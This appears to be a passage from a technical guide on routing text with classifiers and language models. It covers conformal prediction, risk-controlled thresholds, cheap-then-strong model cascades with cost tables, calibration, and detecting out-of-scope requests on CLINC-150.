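Most held-out thresholds kept risk close to the target, but on typed-decisions both Jev and Gemma's readout exceeded it. Jev's observed risk of 4.9% on CLINC-150 is compatible with a true risk of up to 6.6%. The guarantee reduced Jev's coverage on CLINC-150 by 40 points. Gemma's readout had no guaranteed coverage on either benchmark, because nearly all its top probabilities are close to 1 and no candidate threshold could separate them. Recalibrating first would spread them out.

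The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. A random sample of this month's tickets meets this condition for the month's other tickets, but last year's tickets don't if the company has since launched a product. The binomial test also treats the decisions as independent, but each typed-decisions case comes with five questions, so the guarantee is only approximate on that benchmark.

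### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, returns a set of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The simplest version needs n labelled cases that the model didn't train on:

1. For each labelled case, the team computes a score of 1 minus the probability of the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the correct option little probability.
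2. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. With 99 cases this is the 95th smallest. Call it q.
3. For a new case, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.88, the cutoff is 0.12. A ticket with probabilities of 0.60 for billing, 0.32 for technical and 0.08 for account gets a set of two teams, billing and technical, while one with 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 gets only billing. The program can act when the set has one option and pass the case on otherwise.

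The guarantee follows from exchangeability. Among 99 old scores and one new score, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. When it is, the set contains the correct option. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, although poor probabilities lead to larger sets.

This guarantee covers all cases together, so the error rate among automated cases can be higher. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tickets get a single option, which is wrong for 40 of them, and the other 500 get larger sets, which miss the correct team for 10. The sets miss 5% overall, as guaranteed, but the program acts on the 500 single-option tickets and gets 8% of them wrong. A team that wants to limit errors among the automated cases can use Learn-then-Test.

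Conformal sets can also shorten a prompt. In *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning*, Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson (2025) trained a logistic regression on word counts and used it to build 95% conformal sets. A Llama model then chose from each set, given two labelled examples of each option. If the set had only one option, the program skipped Llama. On four datasets, this method used 17% to 55% fewer examples than prompts that list examples of every class.

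With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, average macro-F1 on 27 unevenly distributed emotions rose from 0.286 with the best ordinary prompt to 0.326 with the method. It was about the same on news topics and users' questions, and fell from 0.991 to 0.960 on encyclopedia entries. There is a theoretical reason for the method to do worse than ordinary prompting, though Pantelidis and colleagues see none. A 95% set may leave out the correct class in up to 5% of cases, and Llama then can't choose it. This matters most on tasks where Llama alone is right 99% of the time.

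### What a cascade can gain

In a cascade, a cheap first model passes the cases below its threshold to a second stage. Let e be the share of cases passed on and K the first stage's accuracy on the cases it keeps. On the cases passed on, let S_1 and S_2 be the accuracies of the two stages. The accuracy of the first stage alone, A_1, and of the cascade, A, are

A_1 = (1 − e) × K + e × S_1

A = (1 − e) × K + e × S_2

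Subtracting one from the other leaves

A = A_1 + e × Δ, where Δ = S_2 − S_1

Suppose the first stage would be right on 910 of 1,000 tickets if it decided them all, but it escalates 200. It would have been right on 130 of those 200, and the second stage is right on 160. Then A_1 is 0.91, e is 0.20 and Δ is 0.15, so the cascade's accuracy is 0.91 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.94. The second stage's accuracy on the other 800 tickets doesn't matter, so a model that is more accurate overall but makes the same mistakes as the first stage on the escalated tickets would not improve the cascade's accuracy.

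A similar subtraction shows that the cascade beats the second stage alone only if the first stage is more accurate than the second on the cases it keeps. More often, the aim is to match the second stage at a lower cost. If the stages cost k_1 and k_2 per case, the cascade costs k_1 + e × k_2 per case, because every case goes through the first stage. It saves money only if k_1 / k_2 is below 1 − e.

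Rafe and Das measured many pairs, with thresholds chosen on held-out data. Costs are relative to sending everything to the second stage.

| First stage, then second stage | Passed on | First alone | Second alone | Cascade | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLINC-150* | | | | | |
| this-that-model-1.0, then Jev | 25% | 86.3% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 0.43 |
| this-that-model-1.0, then Gemma-4-31B | 30% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 0.37 |
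| Jev, then Gemma-4-31B | 26% | 91.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 0.64 |
| Kev-9B, then Jev | 56% | 85.0% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 1.08 |
| *Typed-decisions* | | | | | |
| Jev, then Gemma-4-31B | 39% | 73.2% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 0.52 |
| Nimble-9B, then Jev | 86% | 68.5% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 7.55 |

None of these cascades was significantly more accurate than its better stage, but four of the six cost much less than the second stage alone. The small model this-that-model-1.0 is a good first stage on CLINC-150 because its developers started from a model trained on that dataset's labels. By the identity, Jev was about 25 points more accurate than this model on the quarter of requests the model escalated. Using Nimble-9B as the first stage wastes money because it costs more per decision than Jev and still escalates 86% of the cases.

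Rafe and Das summarise two papers that found savings with Jev as the first stage. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests Jev as an automatic judge and found that 95.8% of its confident judgments were correct, compared with 47.7% of the others. Passing the less confident ones to a stronger judge gave 92.5% accuracy, nearly that of the stronger judge alone, for 56.8% of the stronger judge's fee. Ibrahim and Zaki kept most of a leading language model's accuracy on social-science tasks at 56.1% of its cost. But with a cheaper open model as the second stage and a strict threshold, their cascade cost 1.13 times as much as the open model alone.

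### Cascades that start with a trained classifier

For a team with labeled data, a fine-tuned classifier is a natural first stage in a cascade. In *Call My Big Sibling (CMBS)*, de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa on 13 datasets and passed texts to Llama 3.1 8B when RoBERTa's confidence was below about 0.9. When Llama had no training on the task, the cascade scored higher than RoBERTa alone on eight of nine sentiment datasets and took about 8% more time. It gave no consistent gain on the four topic datasets, where Llama alone scored far below RoBERTa.

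Fine-tuning Llama on half the labels made it a better second stage. On one set of film reviews, RoBERTa passed 27% of the sentences to Llama. RoBERTa's macro-F1 on these sentences was 0.65 and Llama's was 0.76. Multiplying the share of sentences passed on by the difference in scores gives the exact gain only for accuracy, but it gives a fair estimate for macro-F1 here too. The estimated gain is 3.0 points, and the actual gain was 3.6.

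de Andrade and colleagues report that this version matched a fully fine-tuned Llama on most datasets in about half the time. Most of that saving came from training on half the labels, because their times include training. On 11 of the 13 datasets, the cascade took slightly longer than the half-trained Llama alone, and on the sentiment datasets its scores were almost the same. A company that trains once and then classifies millions of texts would save more from the cascade, since RoBERTa would handle most of them.

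*AutoRelAnnotator*, by Rokon, Desai and colleagues, describes a system of this kind at Walmart that rates, on a five-point scale, how relevant an advertised product is to a search. All three of its models were trained on 1.2 million labelled pairs. If no model is confident enough, the system decides the rating by a vote among the three.

| Stage that decides | Share of pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
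| DeBERTa encoder (184 million parameters) | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 12.5% | 86.8% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 5.9% | 84.5% |
| Vote of all three | 7.1% | 79.2% |

The cascade was 89.1% accurate and used half the compute of Llama alone, which was 88.9% accurate. The response times in the paper imply a saving of nearly 80%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Fine-tuning mattered far more for accuracy than the cascade did, since GPT-4, now an old model, was right on only 68.2% of the pairs.

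Calibration raised the cascade's accuracy slightly, from 88.2% to 88.5% with temperature scaling, Platt scaling or a single isotonic regression. A separate isotonic regression for each predicted rating raised it to 89.1%, although ECE was higher than with the single regression. A single increasing correction keeps each model's pairs in the same order of confidence, so with fixed thresholds it only changes how many pairs each stage keeps. Separate corrections can change that order, so they can also change which pairs each stage keeps. Rokon and colleagues refit the corrections every quarter on 50,000 recent labels because old corrections gradually made the routing worse.

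### Requests outside every option

A customer may ask whether the company sponsors football clubs, which none of the three support teams handles. The softmax still gives the teams probabilities that sum to one. A program can catch such out-of-scope requests by rejecting those whose highest probability is low or by including an option such as "none of these".

Rafe and Das tested this with 200 requests that fit none of the 150 intents in CLINC-150. The trained classifiers' top probabilities were best at separating these from the 600 ordinary requests, with an AUROC of 0.989 for DeBERTa, 0.975 for BERT and 0.955 for the regression on embeddings. Jev had an AUROC of 0.921, and the better language models were close to it. Qwen3-14B, which gave its probabilities as text, had an AUROC of 0.600.

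A good AUROC doesn't help if the threshold is wrong. The table shows the results when Rafe and Das chose each threshold to keep the risk on ordinary requests near 5%.

| | Ordinary requests routed | Out-of-scope requests accepted | Accepted with a "none" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 92% | 31% | 19.5% |
| Kev-9B | 61% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, readout | 87% | 16.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 95% | 33% | 17% |

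A quarter of the requests in this test were out of scope. In 1,000 requests with the same mix, Jev would route 690 of the 750 in-scope requests, about 32 of them incorrectly, and would also route about 78 of the 250 out-of-scope requests. In total, 14% of the requests it routed would go to the wrong place, despite the 5% target.

The same rule would fail for the fine-tuned DeBERTa. The model is right on 95.3% of ordinary requests, so it meets the 5% target by accepting everything, including every out-of-scope request. To benefit from its AUROC of 0.989, a team has to choose a second, higher threshold using examples of out-of-scope requests.

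Adding a "none" option takes one line of text for a language model or a typed decision model, but a fine-tuned classifier needs a new class and training examples for it. How well the option works depends on the model. Qwen3.6-27B's readout assigned it to 86% of the out-of-scope requests and Jev to 58.5%, but three decision models with two billion parameters or fewer assigned it to at most 16.5%. Qwen also assigned it to 4% of ordinary requests, compared with 0.3% for Jev. Using their own wording and a larger test set, Deußer and colleagues found that Jev put 77.6% of out-of-scope requests in that class, and that 94.1% of the requests it put there were out of scope.

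Passing doubtful requests to a stronger model doesn't solve the problem of out-of-scope requests if that model has to choose from the same list. The CLINC-150 cascades in the table above had no way to reject a request, so they would send every out-of-scope one to some handler. The second stage therefore also needs a "none" option, or a person who can decide that no handler fits.
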